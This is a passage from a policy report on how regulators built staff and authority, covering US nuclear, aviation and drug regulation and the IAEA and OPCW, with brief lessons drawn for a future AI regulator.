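The AEC and the NRC had assumed that a break in a large pipe was the most likely cause of such an accident, and had paid much less attention to small faults and operators' mistakes. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and warned the rest of the industry.

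President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. Its 1979 report accused the NRC of concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety, and found "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top". The NRC had been able to open quickly because it took over experienced staff from the AEC, but some of them had kept the AEC's promotional outlook.

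The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980. It stationed at least two resident inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme it had recently started, and set up an office to study reports from operating reactors. It tightened operator training and required evacuation plans for the area within ten miles of each plant. In 1987 it issued eight times as many fines as in 1978.

New plants took much longer to finish. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor received its construction permit in 1970 and its operating licence in 1976. The second received its permit in 1974 and its licence in 1987. Those 13 years include construction, so the regulator can't be blamed for all of them.

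### Hiring for a second wave

In 2005 Congress offered financial incentives for new reactors. By September 2007 companies had told the NRC to expect 20 applications for 31 reactors within about 18 months, according to GAO's *Nuclear Energy* (2007). The NRC knew roughly which quarter each would arrive in, so it could plan staffing far better than the AEC could in the 1960s.

The NRC estimated that each of the first few applications would take about 100,000 hours of staff time. If all 20 took that long, the total would be 2 million hours, or 1,250 years of work for one reviewer at 1,600 hours of casework a year. Finishing in the 30 months that the NRC allowed for staff review would take 500 reviewers, which happens to be the number of people it planned to have in its new-reactor office in 2008. The real requirement was less certain, because later applications could reuse designs that the NRC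 had already reviewed, and contractors were due to do about a third of the work.

The NRC had 3,110 employees in September 2004, 3,536 in August 2007 and more than 4,000 by 2010. Government Executive's *Nuclear agency goes on hiring spree* (2006) explained that the agency had to hire about 1,300 people to add about 1,000, because others were leaving. Government Executive's *Power Play* (2007) reported that the new-reactor office had 306 staff by June 2007. About a third were recent recruits, and most of the others came from the office that oversaw existing reactors, which lost experienced people.

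Even with this much notice, the NRC was not quite ready for the first applications. Weeks before they were expected, GAO found that the agency was still developing detailed training on the new designs and had no criteria for deciding which applications to review first if it ran short of staff.

By 2010 companies had submitted 18 applications for 28 reactors. But a recession had reduced demand for electricity, and shale gas had made gas-fired power cheap. The Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011 then revived public fears. Only two of the planned reactors have gone into operation, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024. The NRC began to shrink in 2014.

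The NRC's annual budget rose from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010. Inflation and other work would have caused some of the increase anyway, and the larger staff was useful for the safety reviews that followed Fukushima. But the law required the NRC to recover about 90% of its budget in fees, so the owners of existing plants probably paid for much of the unused capacity.

The NRC hired too many people, which was expensive but reversible. The AEC's staff shortage delayed dozens of power plants, and the industry could not recover the lost time. An agency that expects a surge in applications therefore has good reason to hire before they arrive, especially when recruits need years of training. It can limit the cost of a wrong forecast by using contractors for part of the work, as the NRC did.

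### When reactor regulation reached each milestone

| Milestone | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Danger publicly recognised | 1945 | The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Mandate | 1954 | The Atomic Energy Act |
| Opening | 1954 | The AEC set up a regulatory staff |
| First decision | 1956 | The AEC issued construction permits |
| Steady capacity | Early 1960s, lost by 1970 | Few cases at first, then a growing backlog |
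| Proven authority | 1979 | The NRC stopped issuing operating licences |

The AEC took only about two years to go from mandate to first decision because it already had reactor experts, laboratories and offices. When it reached steady capacity is more debatable. A small staff could cope in 1962, when only 14 power reactors were in operation or under construction, but by the late 1960s there was a backlog and a small staff was no longer enough. The NRC later had fewer applications mainly because companies stopped ordering reactors. It received no construction permit applications between 1978 and the 2000s.

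The regulator took 25 years to prove its authority, if dated to the suspension of licensing after Three Mile Island, which affected every company with a plant almost ready to run. One could instead choose 1971, when the interim cooling rules forced some plants to run at lower power. That case is less clear, because the AEC was also withholding the test results behind those rules.

### Is the NRC too strict?

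Many people in the nuclear industry think the NRC's real problem is excessive caution, and that more staff would only produce more demands. In an executive order in May 2025, President Trump accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" to guard against remote risks. There is some evidence of excessive caution. In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin, working for the industry, found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required. In 1997 the commissioners insisted on an extra safety system in a new Westinghouse design, although risk estimates indicated the design was safe enough without it.

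But strict regulation can't explain the whole decline of nuclear construction. Costs were already rising steeply before Three Mile Island, and companies placed their last orders in 1978, the year before the accident. The second wave collapsed largely because of cheap gas and weak demand. Under closer supervision, existing plants also went from running at just over 60% of capacity in the 1980s to above 90% by the early 2000s, though much of that improvement came from better management by their owners.

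The NRC has also been too lenient. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that corrosion had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only about three-eighths of an inch of steel. The NRC did not know about the corrosion and had given the owner six extra weeks to carry out an inspection for a different fault. In its own review, the NRC attributed part of the failure to staff shortages. Inspector posts at the plant had stayed vacant for long periods.

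A regulator that lacks expertise can be both too strict and too slow. Reviewers who can't tell which risks matter tend to ask for more information and add safety margins. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission's staff assumed bad conditions in every possible accident, partly because nobody had tested large reactors. In 2000, after two years of development and trials at eight reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced an inspection system that ranked problems by how much they affected safety. Both the industry and a prominent former critic praised it. The NRC had been working on such methods for years but moved faster after a senator threatened in 1998 to cut its budget by a third.

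The 2025 order required the NRC to revise its rules within 18 months and cut staff outside reactor licensing. By July 2026 the agency was working on more than 25 new sets of rules and expected 25 applications for small and advanced reactors by 2029, many of them for designs that its older rules fit poorly. Longstreth and his co-authors want faster licensing, but they recommend narrower changes and more staff in key offices. They warn that staff and companies may need years to learn a reorganised system, just when the applications are due.

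## US aviation: inspection that grew with the industry

Aviation regulators have had far more accidents to learn from than reactor regulators have. In the first half of 1928, the US Commerce Department counted 390 civil aviation accidents, which killed 153 people. The office that counted them was less than two years old and had started with 15 inspectors. It grew with the industry and eventually became the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

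### An industry that asked for rules

Early pilots often flew a few hundred feet above the ground to follow roads and railways, and landed at night by the light of bonfires. In 1919 President Wilson proposed that the Commerce Department license pilots and inspect aircraft, but Congress did nothing, according to ATC History's *FAA History*.

The aviation industry pressed for federal rules. Its leaders believed that flying could not reach its full commercial potential without safety standards, according to *A Historical Perspective*, the FAA's account of its origins. Opponents distrusted government interference or wanted to leave regulation to the states, the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says. A board appointed by President Coolidge favoured federal regulation, and he signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The Act required the secretary of commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft,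 investigate accidents and run the airways, the marked routes between airports. It also required him to promote aviation, so his department had the same conflicting duties as the Atomic Energy Commission later did.

William MacCracken, a lawyer and former military flying instructor who had helped write the Act, took charge of the department's new Aeronautics Branch in August. He hired the first inspector, Ralph Lockwood, on 6 December. Lockwood inspected his first aircraft the next day (FAA, *The First Federal Aviation Inspector*), more than three weeks before the branch issued its first regulations on 31 December. The branch did not enforce them until 22 March 1927 (FAA, *First AGC1*), so that pilots and companies had time to learn them. It approved its first aircraft type on 29 March and licensed its first pilot, MacCracken himself, on 6 April. These first licensing decisions came about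 ten months after the mandate.

The branch could start with so few inspectors because the industry was tiny and its aircraft were simple. The first type the branch approved was a three-seat biplane. It had approved nine types by June 1927 and 287 by January 1930, according to the FAA's *William P MacCracken Jr*. In April 1927 the branch had three aircraft of its own and hoped to employ 50 inspectors the following year. Its annual budget, which also paid for beacons and radio stations, rose from $550,000 to more than $10 million in five years.

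The branch proved its authority in 1931, five years after it got its mandate. On 31 March a Fokker airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing eight people, including Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. Investigators found that the wing was defective, and on 4 May the branch barred that model from carrying passengers. Most of the aircraft later returned to service, but the required inspections were so expensive that airlines stopped using the planes. Until then, according to Johnson's article on the crash, the branch had kept its accident findings secret. Public pressure forced it to end that policy.

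A company could have challenged most of the rules in court. The Act authorized the secretary of commerce to make the rules, but his subordinates had issued most of them, and some existed only in letters. According to the FAA's chronology of its history, the staff knew about the problem but were too busy with routine work to fix it. In 1936 the department brought in two legal experts from Northwestern University to rewrite the rules, and the main part of the new code took effect in November 1937, eleven years after the first regulations.

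### Crashes and new agencies

The Depression halved the branch's spending between the 1932 and 1934 financial years. In 1933 the branch cut its inspection and licensing staff by 15%, put 14 aircraft into storage and made most applicants travel to the inspectors.

On 6 May 1935 an airliner crashed in Missouri, killing five people, including Senator Bronson Cutting. The Bureau of Air Commerce, as the branch was now called, blamed the weather forecasters, the pilot and the airline's ground staff. A Senate committee chaired by Royal Copeland, the sponsor of the stalled drug bill, blamed the bureau's own faulty navigation aids. Time reported that the committee at one point heard five days of almost unanimous condemnation of the bureau. Five more major crashes followed in the winter of 1936-37, according to Time's *Crash of the Week*.

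Members of Congress introduced more than 30 bills on aviation regulation between 1934 and 1938. The airlines also wanted a new law, partly to limit competition. President Roosevelt signed the Civil Aeronautics Act on 23 June 1938. It created an independent agency to regulate safety, fares and routes, with a separate board to investigate accidents. Two years later Roosevelt abolished the accident board and split the agency into the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which certified aircraft and ran air traffic control, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents.

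Air traffic more than doubled in the decade after the Second World War, but in the 1954 financial year the government cut 1,500 posts at the Civil Aeronautics Administration. Aircraft collided in mid-air 65 times between 1950 and 1955. Controllers kept aircraft apart when pilots were flying on instruments, but in good weather pilots could rely on seeing each other. On 30 June 1956 two airliners flying this way collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board.

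A White House review was already under way. In May 1957 it warned of "a crisis in the making" and recommended a single agency to manage civil and military air traffic. Congress first set up a temporary board to modernise the airways. In April and May 1958, military jets hit two airliners, killing 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for a permanent agency the day after the second collision, and President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August. Regulators had already used their existing powers to ban flying by sight on five busy high-altitude routes from June, so that controllers could separate all the traffic there.

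### Whether flying became safer

No single statistic in these sources covers the whole period, but two measures together give a fair picture.

| Year | Airlines covered | Passenger deaths per 100 million passenger-miles | Fatal accidents per 100 million miles flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | US | 4.5 | |
| 1936 | US | 10 | |
| 1939 | US | 1.2 | |
| 1952 | World | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1959 | World | 1.1 | 1.5 |
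| 1960 | US | | 1.5 |
| 1970 | US | | 0.3 |
| 1990 | US | | 0.1 |

The 1930s figures are converted from Time's *Safety Upstairs*, and the 1950s figures come from the International Civil Aviation Organization, as printed in the New Zealand newspaper *Press*. The later rates are calculated from the accident and mileage figures in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*.

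Ten years after the Air Commerce Act, flying was more dangerous for airline passengers than it had been in 1933. The big improvement came in 1939, when only nine passengers died. No passenger or crew member died in an accident on a US domestic airline in the 17 months to August 1940. The Civil Aeronautics Act may have helped, since it had been in force for seven months when this period began. But airlines had also been switching to the safer Douglas DC-3, and the government was finishing a two-year, $7 million programme to modernise the airways. Rates this low also depend heavily on chance, because a single crash can double a year's deaths.

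The later improvement was too large and lasted too long to be luck. US airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1960 and six in 1990, when they flew more than four times as far. Jet engines were more reliable than piston engines, and radar helped controllers keep aircraft apart. We can't tell from these figures how much the FAA contributed, but it certified the jets and ran the radar. In 2024 nobody died on a major US scheduled airline, according to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*.

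### Delegating the checks

Federal aviation regulators delegated part of their checking to people outside the agency from the beginning. Pilots needed a medical examination, so the Aeronautics Branch approved private doctors to carry it out. It had 57 approved doctors by February 1927 and 188 by October. This was much quicker than hiring, because the doctors were already qualified and had practices around the country.

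In 1940 the government began letting private examiners test new pilots, while its own inspectors made spot checks. A 1950 law allowed private delegates to issue certificates as well as conduct tests. From 1951 manufacturers of small aircraft could apply to supply the information on which the government based its approval. The FAA also appointed engineers at the larger manufacturers to check their employers' designs on its behalf. In 2004 GAO reported that delegates did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work.

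A manufacturer's engineers already know the aircraft, so a regulator that delegates checks to them can start before doing most of the hiring and training it would otherwise need. It needs only enough experts to choose the delegates and check some of their work. Those experts must be able to do the work themselves, but they get less practice as they delegate more of it.

In 2005 the FAA began letting approved manufacturers choose and manage the delegates. Boeing joined this system in 2009. By 2018 Boeing was certifying 96% of its own work, an FAA official told The New York Times. About 45 people in the FAA's Boeing office oversaw about 1,500 people in Boeing's certification unit, or roughly one FAA employee for every 33 Boeing staff.

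### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft crashed into the sea. The same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

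The transportation department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing had meanwhile made MCAS, a part of the flight-control software, more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions concluded that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing had given pieces of information to different groups of FAA staff, and nobody had put them together.

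Boeing's delegates also worked under pressure from their employer. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's delegates knew this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

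After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the aircraft. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than most other regulators. In 1946, by contrast, the FAA's predecessor grounded all 58 Lockheed Constellations immediately after a crash that killed four crew members, and kept them on the ground for six weeks.

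### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer appoints to its certification unit. Manufacturers may not interfere with the work of these appointees, and must tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command. The Act also restricts the FAA from delegating the certification of new safety-critical features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

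Congress kept delegation because the FAA would have needed thousands of extra engineers to do the work itself. Other parts of the reform have been slow. The Act required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for finding and managing safety risks, but the FAA did not issue the final rule until April 2024 and gave manufacturers until May 2027 to comply.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not reinstalled four bolts. The FAA limited production of the aircraft to 38 a month and sent more inspectors to the factory. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, later criticised the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegation for three years from June, let the company issue some final airworthiness certificates again from September, and raised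 the production limit to 42 a month in October. But the FAA lost more safety inspectors than it hired that year, so it still had trouble staffing the checks that delegation requires.

### Whether gradual growth is a good model

American aviation is the best case for letting a regulator grow with its industry. The Aeronautics Branch's inspectors started with biplanes and did not have to predict the jet airliner. Their successors used lessons from accidents to set rules for larger aircraft. Growing with the industry also avoided the expense the nuclear regulator took on in the 2000s, when it hired for a boom that might never come.

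But the regulator often grew only after fatal crashes. Governments cut its budget in the early 1930s and again in 1954, then raised it sharply after crashes embarrassed them. The Civil Aeronautics Administration's budget rose from $116 million in 1954 to $565 million in 1959. AVweb's *In Case You Thought Airline Flying Was Always Safe, Consider 1958* argues that the government largely neglected oversight until crashes made headlines.

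Society could tolerate learning this way because even the Grand Canyon collision, the worst American airline accident up to then, killed only 128 people. Crashes were also frequent and impossible to hide, and they left wreckage for investigators to study. The aircraft changed slowly enough for the lessons to remain useful. The DC-3 entered service in 1936 and still made up 80% of the US airline fleet in 1942.

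Some AI failures are frequent and limited enough for a regulator to learn from in the same way, but they are often harder to see. A job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software may never learn of the mistake. Developers also replace models within months, so investigators may end up reporting on a model that nobody uses any more, although later models may share its faults. With the gravest dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the first incident could kill far more people than any air crash, so a regulator would need enough staff before it happened.

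Even frequent warnings help only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The safety board found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times in just over three years. It concluded in January 2026 that the FAA had put a helicopter route too close to a runway approach and had failed to act on evidence of the danger.

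## US drug review: from 1938 to user fees

American aviation regulators learned mostly from crashes of aircraft already in service. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, has had to judge new medicines before they go on sale since the drug law of 1938. It did not decide most applications by a fixed deadline until the 1990s, and researchers still disagree about whether the deadlines make approvals less safe.

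### Approval by default

Under the 1938 Act, a company could start selling a new drug 60 days after sending in its safety evidence, unless the FDA stepped in. The company did not have to show that the drug worked, or tell the FDA when it began testing the drug on people.

The FDA counted more than 6,000 applications from companies in the first nine years and 13,000 by 1962, or about 540 a year. When Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the agency in 1960, she was one of only seven full-time doctors reviewing them, with four more working part-time. At the average rate, each of the eleven would have had to judge nearly one application a week. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the FDA also put more effort into fighting the abuse of amphetamines and barbiturates than into all other drug problems combined.

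Automatic approval hid the shortage of staff because companies had few delays to complain about. Patients could not tell that nobody had looked closely at the evidence.

The reviewers still developed habits that outlasted the 1938 rules. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the agency, that they were asking whether drugs worked long before the law required it. They needed some idea of a drug's benefit to judge its safety, because a dangerous side effect may be acceptable in a drug that cures a fatal infection but not in one for headaches.

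### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the application to Kelsey, who had just arrived. She had 60 days to respond, and she thought the safety evidence was thin. Several times she told the company that its application was incomplete, which meant it had to submit more data and the 60 days started again. After reading that some British patients had suffered nerve damage, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

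In November 1961 German doctors linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Merrell withdrew its application the following March, 18 months after submitting it. By then it had given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors to try on their patients. The 1938 Act allowed this if the company considered the doctors "qualified experts" and labelled the drug as experimental, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act*.

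Newspapers reported Kelsey's stand in July 1962, and the FDA credits those reports with arousing public interest in drug regulation. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill ready, as Senator Copeland had in 1938. Both houses passed a version of it unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later. The law is best known for requiring proof that a drug is effective, but that requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, because it was an effective sedative.

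From then on, companies had to show that a drug worked through "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies carried out by qualified experts. Participants had to give informed consent. The FDA also gained the power to set manufacturing standards and took over regulating prescription drug advertising, a role it had lost to the Federal Trade Commission in 1938.

The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application and ended automatic approval, so a company now had to wait until the agency approved its drug. A shortage of reviewers had previously meant that patients took drugs nobody had properly checked, but now it meant that patients and companies waited. Anyone designing premarket approval for AI models has to choose whether a model can be released when the regulator hasn't finished reviewing it in time. This choice matters most in the early years, when the regulator is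 bound to be short of staff.

### Checking 3,400 drugs already on sale

The 1962 amendments also required the FDA to check whether the drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone actually worked. The agency lacked the specialists to do this. The review began in earnest only in April 1966, three and a half years after the law passed, when a new commissioner, James Goddard, asked the National Research Council for help.

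The council put 180 specialists on 30 panels, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *The Drug Efficacy Study*. They examined more than 3,400 drugs and judged every claim for each drug separately, making tens of thousands of decisions. They used evidence from the manufacturers, the FDA's files and the medical literature. Two of the panels covered about 300 heart and circulation products, according to *Cardiovascular Drugs*, an editorial on their work.

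The panels finished in 1969. The FDA then had to act on their findings, and the manufacturers fought back. The panels had called Panalba, an antibiotic combination and one of the Upjohn Company's most popular products, hazardous. The FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, predicted that any attempt to remove it would lead to a long legal challenge. Mintz (1969) reported in *Science* that when the FDA tried, Upjohn sued in its home town of Kalamazoo. An appeals court sided with the FDA in 1970 and rejected the idea that good sales were evidence that a drug worked. The same year, the FDA published detailed rules on what counted as an adequate and well-controlled study, eight years after Congress had used the phrase.

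The outside experts took about three years, but the legal process that followed has taken more than fifty. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists final decisions as late as April 2022, including one on a group of bowel drugs in a case opened in 1975. A few cases, including one on amphetamines, were still open, and companies may keep selling a drug while its case is open. The FDA also had to deal with an even larger number of copies that had gone on sale without approval.

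Refusing a new drug is much easier than removing an old one from the market, because the old one has a manufacturer with income to protect and patients who are used to it. The AI Act largely avoids this problem by exempting most high-risk systems already on sale, which saves regulators a great deal of work but leaves unchecked systems in use.

### The drug lag

By the 1970s, doctors and drug companies were complaining of a "drug lag", meaning that new medicines reached Americans years after they reached Europeans. Many blamed the effectiveness requirement. GAO, the federal auditor, looked into the lag at a House subcommittee's request.

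GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1980) followed the 132 applications that companies submitted in 1975. By the end of May 1979, the FDA had approved 69 of them. Approval took an average of 20 months, 17 with the FDA and three with the company, and only one application got through within six months. The average leaves out the other 63 applications, so it understates how long a typical applicant had to wait. The FDA had a legal limit of 180 days, but this could be extended if the company agreed, so the longer reviews were not necessarily illegal.

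GAO also picked 14 drugs that the FDA considered important advances. All but one were available abroad before they were available in the United States. Propranolol, for high blood pressure, was available in Britain more than seven years earlier, and sodium valproate, for epilepsy, was available in Switzerland about six years earlier. These gaps are much longer than 20 months, so slow review can explain only part of them. Companies may also have applied later in the United States or needed longer to run the trials.

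Critics argued that the FDA had the wrong incentives, because approving a dangerous drug led to victims and congressional hearings, while a patient who died for lack of an unapproved one seldom made the news. GAO found some support for this, citing intense scrutiny from Congress and consumer groups as one reason for the FDA's caution. It also noted that some countries had committees of eminent doctors take the criticism for difficult decisions.

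Thalidomide is the obvious argument for slow review. Its application had been pending for 18 months when Merrell withdrew it, and a faster FDA might well have approved it. But that case doesn't justify every delay. GAO found that important drugs often took about as long to review as trivial ones. If the FDA had been spending the extra time thinking carefully about risk, review times would probably have varied more with what was at stake.

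Much of the delay GAO found had more ordinary causes. The FDA's guidelines were vague, and companies and reviewers read them differently. Applications changed hands when reviewers moved on. Companies sent in incomplete applications, then waited months to hear what was missing. The FDA planned to cut processing times by 25% for important drugs and 15% for others, but GAO calculated that approval would still take 15 months or longer.

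### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Approval was even slower by the start of the 1990s, and AIDS patients were demanding faster access to new drugs. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies would pay a fee with each application, and the FDA would spend the money on reviewing drugs and meet agreed deadlines. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* lists the planned fee as $100,000 in 1993, rising to $233,000 in 1996. For many applicants, this was low compared with the cost of delay. An industry source had told GAO in 1980 that each month of waiting cost about $200,000 in clinical studies.

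The fees paid for hundreds of extra reviewers. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Fees then covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviews.

The FDA can meet its deadline for a decision without approving the drug, by telling the company what is wrong with the application. The company then needs more time to fix the problems and apply again. This is one reason the average time to approval can be much longer than the deadline.

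The fees also expire every five years unless Congress renews them. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate new commitments, and Congress considers the agency's record on deadlines. *PDUFA VIII*, from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists, covers the commitments the FDA has proposed for 2028 to 2032.

### More staff, or the industry's money?

Some critics thought the fees had made the FDA too friendly to the companies that paid them, and that this explained the faster approvals. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) tested whether the source of the money mattered. They compared approval times for 843 applications submitted between 1977 and 2000, 16 years without fees and eight with them, against the number of FDA staff and the characteristics of the company applying.

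Review times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. With staff numbers held constant, it mattered much less whether the money came from fees or taxes. At that rate, about 420 extra staff would account for the whole 14-month fall in review times between 1991 and 2001. So Congress could probably have achieved most of the improvement with tax money, if it had been willing to spend it.

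The estimate should not be extrapolated far, because it implies that a thousand extra staff would have cut the 1991 average to zero. The study also measured only speed, so it doesn't show whether an agency partly funded by fees approves drugs it should refuse.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared the safety of drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with that of drugs it approved at other times, in a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They worried that a reviewer with doubts might approve a drug to avoid missing the deadline, and that the problem would come to light only when many people were taking it.

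The FDA objected that their data contained mistakes. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five of the "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, but said the FDA's own records had missed many more. He published the raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of results:

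| Drugs with a later black box warning or withdrawal | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% | 3% |
| After corrections | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

The corrected figures amount to about 13 problem drugs in the near-deadline group and 11 among the rest. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the others, four or five of them would have had problems instead of 13. The dispute is therefore over eight or nine drugs, so a few errors in the records can make a real difference.

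The same pattern could also arise if the deadline had no effect on reviewers, because a drug with worrying data takes longer to review and so is more likely to reach the deadline, and is also more likely to cause trouble later. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli attacked a 2012 follow-up study by Carpenter and other colleagues on these grounds, saying that it omitted obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, as Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also written to the journal about the 2008 study.

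Deadlines probably do some harm at the margin, but the evidence is too thin to say how much. That harm would have to be weighed against the benefit to patients who got good drugs more than a year sooner, and few people have tried to measure both. *Assessing Impacts of PDUFA on FDA Drug Approval Times*, a working paper by economists, noted that there was little quantitative evidence on whether the FDA was too slow or too fast.

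### Why the money worked

By 1992 the FDA had been reviewing drugs for 54 years. It assigned each application to a team with a doctor, a pharmacologist and a chemist, under a supervising doctor who could check a newcomer's work. Companies knew roughly what a good trial looked like, because the FDA had spelled it out in 1970 and argued about it in court. New reviewers were usually already trained in medicine or science. The agency had too few reviewers, but could hire more if it had more money.

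More money would have helped much less in 1962. Even with ten times the staff, the FDA could not have quickly established whether 3,400 old drugs worked, because until then no law had made companies run trials to find out. The Atomic Energy Commission faced the same problem a few years later, when its reviewers had to judge emergency cooling systems that nobody had properly tested.

The figure of 3.3 months per 100 staff therefore describes an agency with settled methods. A new AI regulator would gain less from added staff. As long as researchers disagree about how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, extra examiners will mostly add to the disagreement, and few universities train people for the job. User fees could help later, once the regulator has a method that newcomers can learn. Until then, the money would do more good if spent on research into the tests.

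### The 2025 staff cuts

On 1 April 2025 the US health department dismissed 3,500 FDA employees. Officials said this would not affect reviewers or inspectors. The law firm Skadden predicted in *Mass Layoffs at FDA Could Have the Greatest Impact on Products* (2025) that reviews would suffer anyway, because the cuts had eliminated support offices. Those dismissed included staff who kept the records of new applications, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA staff cuts could disrupt drug reviews*.

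Many reviewers and other staff also left then. The FDA's drug centre lost 746 people and gained six in the last quarter of the 2025 financial year. The agency's biologics centre, which reviews vaccines and gene therapies, was down to 1,339 staff. More than half of that year's departures came in the final quarter, but an analyst quoted by RAPS said many of these people had stopped work months earlier and were only then leaving the payroll.

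Review times barely changed at first despite the FDA's staffing losses. The agency approved 53 novel drugs in 2025, and only two took more than 12 months, both because the company had sent in new data. The consultancy The FDA Group reports this in *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, which summarizes an analysis by Endpoints News. *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) also reported that median review times matched the user-fee goals.

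These figures slightly overstate the agency's performance. Many of the drugs approved in 2025 had been under review since 2024, when the review teams were still fully staffed, and drugs still awaiting a decision at the end of the year are not counted among the approvals. The investment bank RBC looked at missed deadlines instead, and found that the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*.

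Robert Califf, who ran the FDA until January 2025, thinks the cuts have mostly damaged work that has no deadline. He writes in *Federal Service* (Califf, 2026) that the agency is mostly meeting its user-fee goals, but that inspections and the monitoring of drugs already on sale are depleted, and companies can no longer get the same advice from experienced staff while they develop a drug. Califf is hardly neutral about the cuts, but his account is plausible because an agency under pressure would naturally protect the work its funding depends on. Bad advice also takes years to affect review times, because the company first has to run a trial based on it.

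Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, and that a lawyer who advises companies on FDA matters expected the shortage to continue. The FDA still has its rules and methods, so it can rebuild faster than a new regulator could start. But the senior staff who left would have trained the recruits.

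## From signed treaty to first inspections: the IAEA and the OPCW

The FDA can inspect American drug factories because Congress gave it that power, but an international inspectorate needs the consent of each government whose territory it inspects. Governments usually consent by joining a treaty, and it can take years for enough of them to join. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out its first inspection about five years after it was founded. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and don't make new ones, began its first inspection less than five weeks after its treaty took effect.

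### The extra stages

Before international inspectors can visit a chemical plant in Brazil, governments have to negotiate a treaty that allows such visits. Brazil then has to sign and ratify it, normally with its parliament's approval. Many treaties become binding only after a set number of countries have ratified them, a step called entry into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications.

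Member states must agree on procedures, such as how inspectors take a sample and who may see the results. A country with a plant subject to inspection, such as Brazil, must declare that the plant exists. It may refuse individual inspectors without giving a reason, so the IAEA or the OPCW sends it a list of names in advance. For many sites, the agency and the government then negotiate a separate document on what the inspectors may see and do there, which the OPCW calls a facility agreement and the IAEA calls a facility attachment.

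Unlike a national regulator, which needs a mandate from one parliament, an international inspectorate needs the consent of every country it inspects, and a reluctant government can cause delay at any stage.

### The IAEA's first five years

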